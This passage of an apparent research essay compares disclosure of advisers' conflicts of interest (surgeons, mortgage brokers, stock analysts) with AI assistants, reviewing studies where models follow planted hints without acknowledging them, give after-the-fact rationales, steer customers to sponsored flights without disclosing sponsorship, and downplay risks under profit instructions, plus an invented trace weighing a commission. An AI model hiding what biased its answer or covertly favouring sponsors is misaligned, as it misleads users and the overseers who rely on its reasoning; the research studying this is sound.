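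An experiment removed this problem by randomizing disclosure. Researchers showed 447 men without prostate cancer a video in which an actor playing a surgeon described surgery and radiation. His statements resembled those of the real surgeons in the consultations, but the researchers chose at random which men heard him disclose a bias.

| | No disclosure | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Thought the surgeon was likely to be biased | 40% | 66% |
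| Chose surgery | 64% | 74% |

After the surgeon disclosed the bias, more of the men recognised it, but more of them also followed the surgeon's advice. The disclosure made the surgeon seem more trustworthy and competent. In the lottery experiments, compliance rose while trust fell, so disclosure can increase compliance whether it raises or lowers trust.

The rise from 64% to 74% is a proportional increase of about 16%, net of any discounting by the men who noticed the bias. Because the treatments are about equally effective, the experiment shows only that disclosure moved people in the adviser's direction, not that it left them worse off. Disclosure would have done harm if surgery had been the wrong choice.

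Patients may have little basis for judging a surgeon's opinion. According to *Physician recommendations trump patient preferences* (2023), men with prostate cancer based their decisions largely on their urologist's recommendation. The recommendations depended heavily on age and on the Gleason score, a grade of how aggressive a tumour looks under the microscope, but had no relation to the patients' own preferences. Urologists discussed a patient's interest in sex, which treatment can affect, in fewer than 15% of appointments. Disclosing a surgeon's bias doesn't give patients a better basis for judging the advice. Talking to a radiation oncologist might, although that doctor will probably favour radiation.

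### Reacting against the wrong thing

In *A randomized study of how physicians interpret research funding disclosures* (2012), Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues found that the doctors they studied did respond to disclosure. The researchers gave 269 internal medicine specialists abstracts describing trials of three invented drugs. They varied the quality of each trial through features such as its size, dropout rate, length of follow-up and use of randomisation and blinding (NEJM, *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians*, 2012). They also varied what the abstract disclosed about funding.

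The doctors could tell strong trials from weak ones, and they were more willing to prescribe a drug after a strong trial. But whatever a trial's quality, they thought it less rigorous, had less confidence in it and were less willing to prescribe the drug if a drug company had funded the trial. They had the most confidence in trials funded by the US National Institutes of Health, a government agency.

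It is debatable whether this was a mistake. Kesselheim and colleagues worried that doctors would disregard even large, well-designed trials, and the Petrie-Flom Center's *Clinical Research* (2012) reports their view that a trial's rigour should be a primary determinant of its credibility. This would be right if abstracts contained everything that mattered, but they leave a lot out. Industry-funded trials more often report positive conclusions, and internal documents released through lawsuits have shown companies selectively reporting favourable results. A doctor can't detect a missing result by checking the sample size, so it is reasonable to discount a well-designed industry-funded trial somewhat, though it is hard to know by how much.

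The internists also knew that the trials were invented and that the study was about funding disclosure. This may have made them pay more attention to the funder than they would in a busy week, and it could partly explain why the general practitioners and psychiatrists reacted so differently.

Borrowers offer a clearer example of discounting gone wrong, because the disclosure contained the correct answer. In 2002, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed that mortgage brokers disclose what lenders paid them. A broker can earn a premium from the lender by arranging a loan at a higher interest rate than the lender requires. On a $100,000 loan, an extra quarter of a percentage point was worth about $1,000. The broker could keep this money or pass it on to the borrower through lower upfront charges. The department hoped disclosure would help borrowers notice an expensive loan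 and bargain for a better one.

Lacko and Pappalardo (2004) tested the proposal in *The Effect of Mortgage Broker Compensation Disclosures on Consumers and Competition*, a study for the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. They showed 517 recent mortgage customers the costs of two loans and asked which was cheaper and which they would choose. One loan represented a broker's offer and the other a direct lender's, but the forms did not label them as such. Three of the five groups of customers each saw a different version of a disclosure of the broker's payment. The proposal did not require the direct lender to disclose its earnings, even if it earned just as much from the loan.

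Each person compared the loans twice, once when the broker's loan was cheaper and once when the two cost the same.

| Form | Chose the cheaper broker loan | Chose the dearer lender loan | Equal costs: chose the broker | Equal costs: chose the lender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original form, no disclosure | 94% | 0% | 1% | 3% |
| Original form, disclosure | 65% | 25% | 5% | 57% |
| Revised form, no disclosure | 85% | 3% | 7% | 7% |
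| Revised form, disclosure | 70% | 16% | 17% | 46% |
| Revised form, disclosure in the agency's wording | 60% | 27% | 13% | 48% |

The remaining participants said they would take either loan, would take neither, or didn't know. Almost nobody chose the more expensive loan when there was no disclosure, but between about one in six and one in four did when there was.

The arithmetic of the original form suggests how this could happen. Suppose a broker and a direct lender offer the same loan, and each charges the borrower $1,500 to arrange it. The broker also receives $2,500 from the company that funds the loan. The broker's form would start with a charge of $4,000, subtract the $2,500 and end with $1,500, while the direct lender's form would show only $1,500. A borrower who compared $4,000 with $1,500 would choose the direct lender and think the disclosure had helped. Lacko and Pappalardo suspect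 that the larger figure caused much of the confusion, but they consider this somewhat speculative because many people gave only general reasons for their choice.

People who saw the disclosure judged costs less accurately than those who did not, even when they were very certain of their answer or could explain the disclosure. Among those who saw it and were very certain which loan was cheaper, 73% were right, compared with 90% of everyone who did not see it. Only about a quarter of the people asked to explain the disclosure did so correctly. Of those, 55% had answered both questions about cost correctly, compared with 88% of people who had never seen a disclosure. Free answers are difficult to classify, so some of the people counted as explaining it correctly may have repeated the words without understanding them.

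The experiment used short forms to make sure that people read the disclosure. Many would miss it in a real stack of mortgage papers, which in this case would protect them. The experiment also had no broker recommending a loan, so it tested how disclosure affects a comparison of offers, not how people discount advice.

Lacko and Pappalardo later tested forms that explained what the loan would cost. ALTA's *FTC Releases Mortgage Study* (2007), a notice from a title insurance trade association, describes 36 in-depth interviews and tests with 819 mortgage customers. The clearer forms significantly helped people recognise the costs, especially for complex loans. Borrowers needed to know what they would pay, and learning what the broker earned was a poor substitute. Similarly, a traveller can get more from seeing the £120 fare next to the £230 one than from learning the exact size of the commission.

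### Investors who discount, and investors who don't

Stock analysts publish recommendations on a scale from "strong sell" to "strong buy". They have several reasons to be generous. Buy recommendations can interest any investor, while sell recommendations mainly concern people who already own the stock. Companies may also stop talking to analysts who criticise them. The pressure is greatest on affiliated analysts, whose employer belongs to a bank that helps the company issue its shares.

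Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2007), in *Are small investors naive about incentives?*, studied how investors responded to analysts' stock recommendations. The 2004 working paper, *Are Investors Naive About Incentives?*, bases its results mainly on New York Stock Exchange trades between February 1994 and July 2001. Fewer than 5% of recommendations were to sell, and affiliated analysts were more positive than unaffiliated ones.

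The researchers could not see who was trading, so they used the size of each trade as a guide. They treated trades below $20,000 as those of individuals and trades above $50,000 as those of institutions such as pension funds. They then looked at whether buyers or sellers were unusually eager on the day of a recommendation and the day after. For analysts without an affiliation, they found this pattern:

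| Recommendation | Large investors | Small investors |
|---|---|---|
| Strong buy | Bought | Bought, about twice as strongly |
| Buy | No clear reaction | Bought |
| Hold | Sold | No clear reaction |
| Sell or strong sell | Sold | Sold |

Large investors treated each positive or neutral recommendation as one step lower on the scale, and they reacted even less to positive recommendations from affiliated analysts. Small investors took the recommendations literally and, apart from a handful of "strong sell" recommendations, did not distinguish between affiliated and unaffiliated analysts.

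Over a year, a portfolio that followed affiliated analysts' advice literally fell 17.8% short of the return expected from market movements. The shortfall was 4.5% for a portfolio that followed unaffiliated analysts.

Investors could find out which bank had worked for a company, often with a few clicks, but nobody placed a warning beside every recommendation, so this was not an experiment on disclosure. Small investors may not have known which analysts were affiliated. Malmendier and Shanthikumar accept that this explains part of the difference, but argue that it can't explain all of it. Anyone who followed recommendations regularly could have noticed that analysts hardly ever said "sell" and discounted all their recommendations. Small investors could also have turned to firms that never helped companies to issue shares, whose recommendations were the least inflated. Instead, they reacted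 less strongly to these firms' positive recommendations, although the difference falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Small investors still took positive and neutral recommendations literally when the researchers included only analysts whom a leading trade magazine had ranked among the best. This suggests that the result doesn't arise just because small investors happened to follow worse analysts.

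Small investors changed how they responded to analysts' recommendations when the conflicts of interest became a scandal. In August 2001, an investor who blamed biased recommendations for his losses won a settlement, and news coverage grew sharply. Small investors then reacted less strongly to recommendations. In May 2002, the investment bank Merrill Lynch reached an initial settlement with the state of New York, and the public learned that one of its analysts had publicly recommended stocks while privately calling them "crap". After that, small investors began to sell in response to "hold", as large investors had done for years, and to buy when independent analysts said "buy".

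The scandals had an effect that years of available information had not, perhaps because they showed people how far a public recommendation could be from an analyst's real opinion. But the advice was also changing. Affiliated analysts had almost never said "sell" before 2002, and some began to that year. In a dissertation on the reforms that followed, Dong found that small traders became more confident in analysts' recommendations and traded more profitably. The reforms were meant to weaken conflicts of interest, so small investors may have done better because the advice improved, as it did when Church and Kuang combined disclosure with penalties.

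### What separates good discounting from bad

These studies cover different people, decades and decisions, and none isolates a single condition for discounting well. Comparing them can still rule out some simple explanations.

There is less evidence about timing than about the other conditions. The hospital patients received their letters before the appointment, when they had no advice to apply the information to, which might explain why nothing changed. If so, a disclosure should work better next to the recommendation. But patients whose surgeons disclosed their bias during the consultation did not use the information well, and neither did borrowers who saw the broker's payment while comparing loans. A pause after the disclosure may help more, as it did in the lottery experiments.

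People can act on a suspicion when they have an alternative. An investor can simply not buy a stock, while a patient who doubts a doctor has to find another one. But in the mortgage experiment, disclosure pushed people towards the alternative even when the broker's loan was better. They needed to compare the two on the same terms, and the one-sided disclosure made this harder. If only one of two booking assistants disclosed its commissions, travellers could make the same mistake and switch to the other, which might be earning just as much.

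Expertise seems to help, but it isn't enough. General practitioners, psychiatrists and internists responded to funding disclosures in different ways, though all have medical training. Research experience may matter more than medical training, since the Dutch psychiatrists with more scientific experience found the trial less credible. Psychiatrists who received visits or money from drug companies found it more credible, so experts can have conflicts of interest of their own. Professional investors have a further advantage over doctors because they see many recommendations and later learn how the stocks performed. An institution that keeps believing inflated advice also risks losing its clients.

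People's knowledge of the direction and size of the bias best explains these cases. Large investors behaved as if they knew that recommendations were about one step too high, which they could correct by lowering each one by a step. Small investors moved towards the same correction after the scandals, without any obvious increase in their financial training. This suggests that expertise matters partly because people who gain it learn how biased the advice usually is.

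A useful disclosure would state how much the adviser's bias affects the advice, rather than the size of the payment. Borrowers knew exactly how much the broker was paid and still misjudged the loan. The surgeons' patients knew the direction of the bias but couldn't tell whether the surgeon would have recommended an operation without it. For a traveller, a useful disclosure would state how often a commission changes the recommendation, or how much more the recommended flight tends to cost.

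## Does a model's reasoning mention what biased its answer?

A model's reasoning often mentions what biased its answer, but the share of biases it mentions, f, varies too much to be given a single value. In tests published in 2026, 12 models acknowledged a planted cue between 40% and 90% of the time when they had followed it. A 2025 study of two models found rates of 25% and 39%. In all of these tests, researchers had written the cues into exam questions. There is good evidence that models favour sponsors, but much less evidence on whether their reasoning traces mention it.

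### How a hint test works

Researchers usually estimate f with a hint test. They plant a hint towards one answer and check whether a model that follows the hint mentions it. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) compares this to slipping a student a note with an answer before an exam, then checking whether the student's written working mentions the note.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 498 multiple-choice questions from school subjects to graduate-level science. Each model first answers a question without a cue, then answers it again with an extra line, such as a claim that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C, where C is a wrong option chosen at random. The case counts as influenced only if the model switches from another answer to C. Another model then reads the trace and judges whether the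 trace acknowledges the professor's influence. The acknowledgement rate is the share of influenced cases with such an acknowledgement. This is the right kind of share for f because it covers only answers that the cue appears to have changed.

Young used five written cues: the professor's opinion, an answer the model had supposedly given earlier, an answer key in the question's metadata, the answer an automated grader would mark correct, and an answer key obtained without authorisation. A sixth cue moved the wrong answer to position A without adding any text. Cues changed the answer 20% to 45% of the time, depending on the model, and the written cues influenced the answer in 10,276 cases.

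### What the test cannot show

A switch from B to C does not prove that the cue caused it, because Young asked each question only once without a cue, and an unsure model might have chosen C on another run anyway. Such switches would count as unacknowledged influence and make the acknowledgment rate too low. The test also misses cues that only strengthened an answer the model would already have given. A sponsor can have that effect, for example by making a model recommend a flight more warmly.

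If the trace doesn't mention the cue, that isn't evidence that the model was trying to hide it. The cue's influence may never have reached the text, or the trace may reflect it indirectly. Barez and colleagues cite Zaman and Srivastava's warning that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but still consider any notable amount of unfaithfulness a risk. Even a trace that mentions the cue may leave out something else that influenced the answer.

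The hardest decision is what counts as a mention. Young used two methods. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each trace's reasoning depended on the cue. The second counted any trace with a telling phrase, such as a reference to what the professor believed, as a mention and sent the rest to a panel of three models. The overall mention rate was 69.7% with the first method and 82.6% with the second.

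| Cue | Influenced answers | Reasoning depended on the cue | Phrase search, then panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's supposed earlier answer | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| Professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Answer key in metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Answer the grader expects | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unauthorised answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

About half the traces passed the first method, and nearly all counted as mentioning the professor under the second. Either figure could be right for f. A bare mention gives readers something to notice, but if a trace mentions the professor, then includes a promise to solve the problem independently and ends with C, a reader could reasonably conclude that the professor made no difference.

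The choice greatly affects how much the display can raise readers' reliance and still protect them. Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that summaries keep 60% of mentions, and that readers notice half of those and remove 60% of each bias they notice. The display then protects readers if it raises their reliance by less than about 11% when f is 53.9%, or less than about 21% when f is 97.3%.

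### How the rates have changed

Turpin and colleagues ran an early version of the test in 2023. According to Barez and colleagues, Turpin's team arranged the options in a prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position even when the option there was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' explanations never mentioned the position and justified whichever answer the models had reached.

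In tests Anthropic ran in 2025, the reasoning model Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the cues it had used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The traces that left out the cue were longer on average, so brevity alone doesn't explain the omissions. Anthropic also trained models in settings that rewarded them for choosing a wrong answer that matched a hint. The models learned to choose that answer in more than 99% of cases, but in most settings they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. In one example, a model was given a medical question about which food or condition increases cancer risk, with a hint towards fish. Its trace contains a long argument for fish and no mention of the hint. The argument makes a biased answer look reasoned, although a knowledgeable reader could spot its flaws.

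The rates in Young's 2026 study are much higher. On the stricter method, they range from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Part of the difference comes from the test itself, since DeepSeek-R1's rate was 39% in Anthropic's study and 74.8% in Young's. Young's study used more explicit cues and a broader criterion for acknowledgement, and the model may also have changed between the studies.

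A model's size was a poor predictor of its rate. The two 32-billion-parameter models that Young tested scored 56.3% and 81.0%. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) tested models on science questions where a hint had changed the answer, and found rates of 89.4% for Qwen3-8B and 54.3% for the larger DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B.

The newest models in Young's study date from early 2026, so its rates may not apply to the models people use now. In the two families where Young compared an older and a newer reasoning model, the newer one more often acknowledged what had biased its answer (89.9% versus 74.8% for DeepSeek, and 68.3% versus 56.3% for Qwen). Two pairs are too few to establish a trend, especially when the same model's rate can differ by 36 percentage points between studies.

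### Which influences are easiest to miss?

In Young's results, models acknowledged social pressure least and rule-breaking most. Young suggests that safety training may encourage models to flag an unauthorised answer key, while nothing similar encourages them to acknowledge deferring to an expert. Anthropic's results only partly fit this explanation. For the group of cues that included unauthorised access, Claude's acknowledgement rate was 41%, above its average, but DeepSeek-R1's was 19%, well below its own.

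It is hard to say where a commission would fall on this scale. A commission would reach the model as a routine instruction from the company that operates the assistant, so the model may be no more likely to mention it than to mention an instruction to be polite.

Influences that are not text may be the hardest to find. Moving the wrong answer to position A changed only 186 answers, and Young left these out of the comparison between cues, partly because there were no planted words to search for. Turpin and colleagues also used a position cue, and no explanation mentioned it. An assistant that favours whichever flight is listed first could have the same kind of bias.

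Young also searched for key phrases in the traces and the final answers separately. On average, about 87.5% of traces mentioned the cue, compared with 28.6% of answers. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, mentioned it in 93% of its traces and none of its answers. Young describes this as suppression, but the instructions told the models to select exactly one answer, and a short answer has little room for anything else. People who see only the answer miss most of these mentions. They could learn much more from a summary of the trace if it keeps the mention.

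### Asking the model to explain itself

A traveller who doubts a recommendation might ask the assistant for its reasons. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*. They wrote the influence into the model's reasoning trace themselves, so they knew what had changed its answer.

The researchers used 50 requests for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Without interference, the three models they tested included an expected item, such as Albert Einstein in that list, more than 99% of the time. The researchers then added a sentence to the start of the model's reasoning trace, and the model continued as though it had written the sentence. A plausible version gave a mild reason to avoid Einstein, such as the use of his name by pseudoscientific groups. An extreme version stated that he was human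 and that the model hated humans. Afterwards, they asked the model why Einstein was missing.

| Model | Kept the item, plausible reason | Kept the item, extreme reason | Disclosed the plausible reason | Disclosed the extreme reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 7.1% | 8.1% | 70.9% | 17.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43.6% | 26.4% | 35.3% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.9% | 7.8% | 14.2% | 1.0% |

The planted sentences changed most of the lists, which is strong evidence that the text of a trace affects the answer. But when asked for their reason, the models often gave a different one, such as wanting a range of scientific fields. They disclosed the extreme reason much less often than the plausible one.

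The disclosure rates are probably somewhat too low. An explanation counted as disclosure only if it repeated the planted reason and presented it as the model's own. Hao and colleagues also say in one place that they asked the follow-up question only after a changed list, and in another that they asked it after all 30,000 lists. If they included unchanged lists, some models had to explain an omission that hadn't happened. This could matter for DeepSeek-R1, which kept the expected item in 44% of lists after being given the plausible reason.

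The experiment measured whether a later explanation repeated an influence that was in the trace from the start, so these rates are not estimates of f. They suggest that asking "Why did you recommend this flight?" could produce a second rationale that leaves out the commission. A traveller would do better to ask for the cheapest non-stop fare, because they can check the reply without relying on the model's explanation of its own reasoning.

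### A sponsor in the instructions

Wu and colleagues studied a commercial influence directly, in the experiment where 18 of 23 models recommended a sponsored flight more than half the time. They put the influence in the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions to the model. They tested three wordings: a request to prioritise displaying flights from three sponsoring airlines, a request to try to guide customers towards them, and a statement that company guidelines recommended favouring them. All three were suggestions, so a model could recommend the cheaper flight without disobeying an order. The choice of wording made no significant difference.

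Each customer wanted to fly from New York to Mumbai and had two options with similar schedules. The sponsored flight cost $1,200 to $1,500, and the other cost $500 to $699. Wu and colleagues describe the sponsored flight as almost twice as expensive, but given these ranges, it was more than twice as expensive on average.

The researchers measured disclosure in a separate task, in which the customer asked to book a particular unsponsored flight. They checked whether the assistant brought up a sponsored alternative and, if so, whether it told the customer about the sponsorship. Across all models and conditions, the assistant failed to disclose the sponsorship about 65% of the time. The figures for five of the models are averages over customer types and, where available, over versions with and without reasoning.

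| Model | Recommended the sponsored flight | Raised a sponsored alternative without disclosing the sponsorship |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 37% |
| Qwen3 Next | 70% | 69% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28% | 98% |

The second column covers only replies that raised a sponsored alternative. A model can favour sponsors often and also disclose them fairly often, or do neither. Claude Opus 4.5 recommended the sponsored flight least often and almost never disclosed a sponsorship. The missing disclosure matters less here because the model also almost never described the sponsored alternative more positively than the customer's own choice.

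Reasoning affected recommendations differently for well-off and poorer customers, whom the prompt distinguished by details such as a job as a neurosurgeon or in a fast food restaurant. When models reasoned before answering, the rate at which they recommended the sponsored flight rose by 17.5 percentage points for well-off customers and fell by 9 points for poorer customers, although the fall could be due to chance. Claude Opus 4.5 was an exception and never recommended the sponsored flight to well-off customers when it reasoned.

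A complete trace would therefore also have to mention the customer's apparent wealth, which may matter more than the size of the commission. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo with different commissions and customers. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate of sponsored recommendations by at most 7 percentage points, while raising the customer's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased it by about 80 points. Customers of this assistant would learn very little about the bias from the size of the commission, just as borrowers learned little from what a lender paid their broker.

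### Do the traces name the sponsor?

Wu and colleagues report what the assistants told customers, but not whether their reasoning traces mentioned the sponsors. Maier and colleagues found some evidence on this through a mistake in their first attempt to reproduce the disclosure results. The model that judged the replies could also see the reasoning. Some traces contained the heading "Sponsoring Partners", copied from the system prompt, and the judge counted this as disclosure even though the customer had been told nothing. They corrected the mistake by removing the reasoning before judging.

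So traces name sponsors at least some of the time, including in some cases where the answer does not. The mistake doesn't give a rate for f, because the researchers did not count how many biased recommendations came with such a trace. It also shows that a trace can repeat the list of sponsors with no acknowledgment that the list decided the choice.

*The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) examines how commercial instructions appear in models' reasoning when they give business advice. The experiment gave eight models company documents with an ambiguous safety problem, such as a rising number of workplace incidents that a staff expert had played down. In some trials, the system prompt also made maximising the company's profitability the model's main objective. The prompt did not ask the model to play down risks, and it warned against missing serious ones.

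With this instruction, models accepted the expert's reassurance 6.8 percentage points more often. They recommended taking the problem to the board in 60.5% of trials, down from 74.4% without it. Models acknowledged the risk in almost every trace, with or without the instruction, but the share of traces in which they used financial reasons to dismiss it rose from 24.2% to 36.1%.

So does not report how many of the changed judgements came with a trace that mentioned the instruction, but a rough comparison suggests that the added leniency usually left some sign in the trace. The share of cases in which the model acknowledged the risk, dismissed it for financial reasons and accepted the reassurance rose by 5.5 points, from 6.4% to 11.9%, which is most of the 6.8-point increase. Readers might still miss this sign, because nearly a quarter of traces dismissed the risk for financial reasons even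 without the instruction. They could not tell from a financial argument alone that the operator had asked for one.

In other traces, models present the influence as good judgement. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examines cases where models should follow a source but replace its content with their own view. In one set of tests, Claude Sonnet argued for overriding the source in 65.1% of its traces, often by calling it misinformation. GPT-4o most often failed by discussing the document's structure without mentioning the override. Readers can find something to question in Claude's traces, but only if they know that the task was to follow the source.

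### When a model has to write its reasoning down

One objection to the hint tests is that the questions were too easy. Anthropic acknowledges that its questions did not require written reasoning, and suggests that on harder tasks a model might have to mention what it is really doing. This fits the whiteboard analogy, in which a model has to write down any reasoning that is too long to do between two words.

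The argument is sound for the parts of a task that need writing, but a bias may not be one of them. Two of the requirements for faithfulness help to explain why. Jia and colleagues call them necessity, meaning that the answer depends on the trace, and completeness, meaning that the trace includes everything in the prompt that affects the answer. With P for the prompt, C for the trace and A for the answer, they write completeness as:

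I(P; A | C) ≈ 0

I is the information that P gives about A once C is known. The reply about harder tasks concerns whether the trace is necessary, but disclosure depends on whether it is complete, and a necessary trace can still be incomplete. Suppose the traveller wants to visit five cities on a fixed budget. The assistant may have to write down fares and connections to find a workable route, which would make the trace necessary. If two routes work equally well, the operator's line about the sponsoring airline can still determine which one the assistant picks without appearing in the trace.

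Some evidence suggests that influences can take hold before any reasoning appears. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) describes work by Mirtaheri and Belkin with probes, tools that make predictions from a model's internal activity. Probes used before the model had written a word were about as good at predicting whether it would use a hint as another model that read the entire reasoning trace. Probes used after the trace did better, so the writing still made a difference, but not all of that difference was visible to a reader.

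Favouring a named airline takes no calculation, but a more complicated commercial bias could require written reasoning. An assistant that had to find the most profitable of 50 itineraries, each with a different commission rate, would probably need to work out the commissions, which would then appear in its trace.

An assistant can introduce a bias of taste or framing even more easily, by treating 20 minutes as worth an extra £110, putting the sponsored flight first or calling it the more convenient choice. A single word can be enough for any of these. In So's study, instructions to maximise efficiency or use sound business judgement made models about as lenient as an instruction to maximise profit. Models told to maximise profit also rated the same risks as less severe. Once a model has judged a risk to be minor, the rest of the trace can follow logically from that judgement without explaining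 what led to it.

Training might make traces more complete. Anthropic trained Claude on difficult mathematics and programming problems, expecting it to rely more on its written reasoning and so mention hints more often. The rate of mentions rose at first but levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. Jia and colleagues changed how models learn, for example by preventing training from directly strengthening the path from prompt to answer. Shortcuts then became more visible in the traces of fairly small models working on arithmetic and code repair. These methods rely on tasks where a computer can check the answer, which isn't possible for questions such as whether arriving 20 minutes earlier is worth £110.

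## What is lost between the reasoning and the summary the user sees?

For the main commercial chatbots, there is no good estimate of s, the share of biases mentioned in the reasoning that the summary keeps. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google withhold their models' raw traces, so outsiders can't normally compare a summary with the text it condenses. The loss could matter a lot, because traces in Young's tests mentioned the planted cue about three times as often as answers did.

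### From trace to panel

After the model generates a trace, a summariser shortens it and may leave out material that the company does not want to show. The interface then displays the result, hides it behind a button or omits it.

According to Anthropic, the Claude model that did the reasoning never receives the summary, so a sentence about a commission can influence the recommendation even if the summary omits it.

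The summariser may also have to judge what is important before the model has finished reasoning. Claude's summaries can appear bit by bit, and Google offers rolling summaries while Gemini is still generating its trace. A summariser that works through a trace in pieces could read the mention of the commission before the model has chosen a flight, when it still looks like background. With Claude Opus 4.6 and earlier models, the first few lines of the displayed text are more detailed than the rest, so an early mention of a commission is probably more likely to be shown than a late one.

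A company other than the model provider often controls the interface. Developers who build products on these models receive the summary as ordinary text. In the flight example, the developer is the operator that earns the commission. It decides whether to request a summary and whether to show it, and it could delete a sentence before showing it. The traveller might therefore learn nothing about the commission even if the provider's summariser works perfectly.

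A folded panel lowers n, the share of biases that readers notice, but doesn't change s, because anyone who opens the panel can still read the mention. Without a summary, the traveller gets no disclosure, but also no rationale that could increase their trust.

### What the companies display

With their recent models, all three companies give developers a summary only on request. Google's *Gemini の思考*, a Japanese version of its developer guide, covers newer models than the English one and confirms that only the final answer is returned by default.

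| Company | Recent model in its guide | Can developers get the raw trace? | Can they get a summary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | No | On request |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | No | On request, sometimes after verifying their organisation |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | No | On request, but it may be empty |

These rules apply to developers, and the companies' own chat apps may have different settings. Anthropic is also testing an option that hides the reasoning but returns the short progress updates that some models write between actions such as searches. Users could easily mistake an update about checking fares for an account of the model's reasoning, although it mainly describes what the assistant is doing.

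Even a developer who asks for a summary may not get one. Google warns that the summary can be empty if a request is so simple that the model did little reasoning. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a reply apparently from company staff describes missing summaries as expected behaviour under some conditions, especially when the model has access to tools. A flight assistant needs tools to look up fares. The reply concerns o3, an older model, and mentions an improved process for GPT-5. But the problem may have continued. In another thread, *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, JD42 reported that one of the summary settings had stopped returning any text.

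Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers receives every token it generates, including the reasoning trace. In 2025, the technology news site VentureBeat named DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B as alternatives for businesses that wanted full access to the reasoning. However, a company that builds a travel assistant on an open-weight model can still hide the trace from travellers.

### How summaries replaced full traces

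OpenAI withheld the raw trace when it released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. In February 2025, it changed the display for a later model, o3-mini, to reflect the reasoning more clearly. Users still thought the display read like a summary, and OpenAI acknowledged the limitation, according to TestingCatalog's *ChatGPT update adds canvas sharing and improved reasoning transparency*.

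Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning trace, but the later Claude 4 models returned a summary, according to Anthropic's *Extended thinking* and AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*. On newer models, even the summary is off by default.

Google once announced on its forum that it would show reasoning traces only in AI Studio, its website for developers, and stop returning them through its API. In 2025, it replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro's raw traces with summaries. VentureBeat reports that developers called this a "massive regression" because they could no longer see where the model had gone wrong. Logan Kilpatrick, a product manager at Google DeepMind, replied that the change was "purely cosmetic", meaning that the model worked as well as before. That may well be true, but a change to the display can still remove the only mention of a bias.

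### The case for summarising, and the objection

Raw traces can be very hard to read. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, told VentureBeat that DeepSeek-R1 had produced 30 pages of "pseudo-English" while solving a simple planning problem. Kilpatrick also said that very few people read the traces in the Gemini app.

A second reason is that the raw trace may contain harmful content that OpenAI doesn't want users to see, because the company can't train the trace to follow its policies or please users. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) explains that OpenAI wants to monitor traces for problems such as signs that a model is manipulating the user, and argues that this works only if the model is free to express its reasoning unaltered.

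This argument has some force for disclosure too. If companies trained traces to look good to customers, models might learn to leave out anything embarrassing, such as a commission. Hiding the trace could therefore keep f, the share of biases that the trace mentions, higher. But then only the company can check the trace for manipulation, and the person who might be manipulated has to rely on the summary. OpenAI acknowledges that hiding traces has disadvantages, and says it tries to partly make up for them by teaching the model to repeat useful ideas from the trace in its answer. In the flight example, the answer might repeat that the flight saves 20 minutes but leave out who pays for the recommendation.

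Companies also want to prevent distillation, in which a competitor trains a cheaper model on the reasoning traces of a better one. OpenAI listed competitive advantage among its reasons in 2024, and its current guide describes safeguards against distillation. Anthropic says it summarises to prevent misuse, but doesn't specify what kind. Preventing copying is a good reason to omit the detailed steps of a difficult proof, but a rival would learn very little from a sentence about an airline's commission, so a summary could include such influences and still protect the method. The operator may separately want to keep its instructions confidential, but that interest conflicts directly with the traveller's.

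The main objection to summaries is that users can't check them against the reasoning they summarize. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, software developer Willison (2024) complains that OpenAI charges for reasoning tokens but hides what they contain. Users can sometimes check whether a summary makes sense. In an example from Anthropic's guide, Claude finds the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, and the summary includes every division, so anyone can redo the arithmetic. But users can't check whether a summary leaves out part of the reasoning. Asking the model to reproduce its reasoning in the answer may not help, because Anthropic warns that several of its recent models might refuse.

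Kambhampati compares a summary to the solution a teacher presents after solving a new problem with many false starts, tidied so that students can follow it. Leaving out the false starts works well for teaching, but they may be what a reader needs when the summary is meant as disclosure. If a model first chose the £120 flight and then switched to the £230 one because of the commission, a tidy explanation of the final choice would remove the best evidence of bias.

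Publishing the raw trace would keep every mention (s = 1), but readers would probably notice a smaller share of them (a lower n). In the earlier invented example, the summary kept 60% of mentions and readers noticed half of those, so 30% reached them. A raw trace would do better only if readers noticed more than 30% of its mentions, which seems unlikely if it runs to 30 pages. Publishers could avoid this choice by offering both, so that most people could read the summary and a few could check it against the trace.

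### One trace, two summaries

The following trace and summaries are invented. The assistant is choosing between the two flights from Manchester to Lisbon:

1. The user wants a non-stop flight to Lisbon.
2. Two flights match, one at £120 and one at £230.
3. The £230 flight is 20 minutes shorter.
4. Both fares include a cabin bag.
5. Both flights leave in the morning.
6. The operator earns a commission on the £230 flight and wants me to favour that airline.
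7. The user hasn't mentioned a budget.
8. Saving time is a real advantage.
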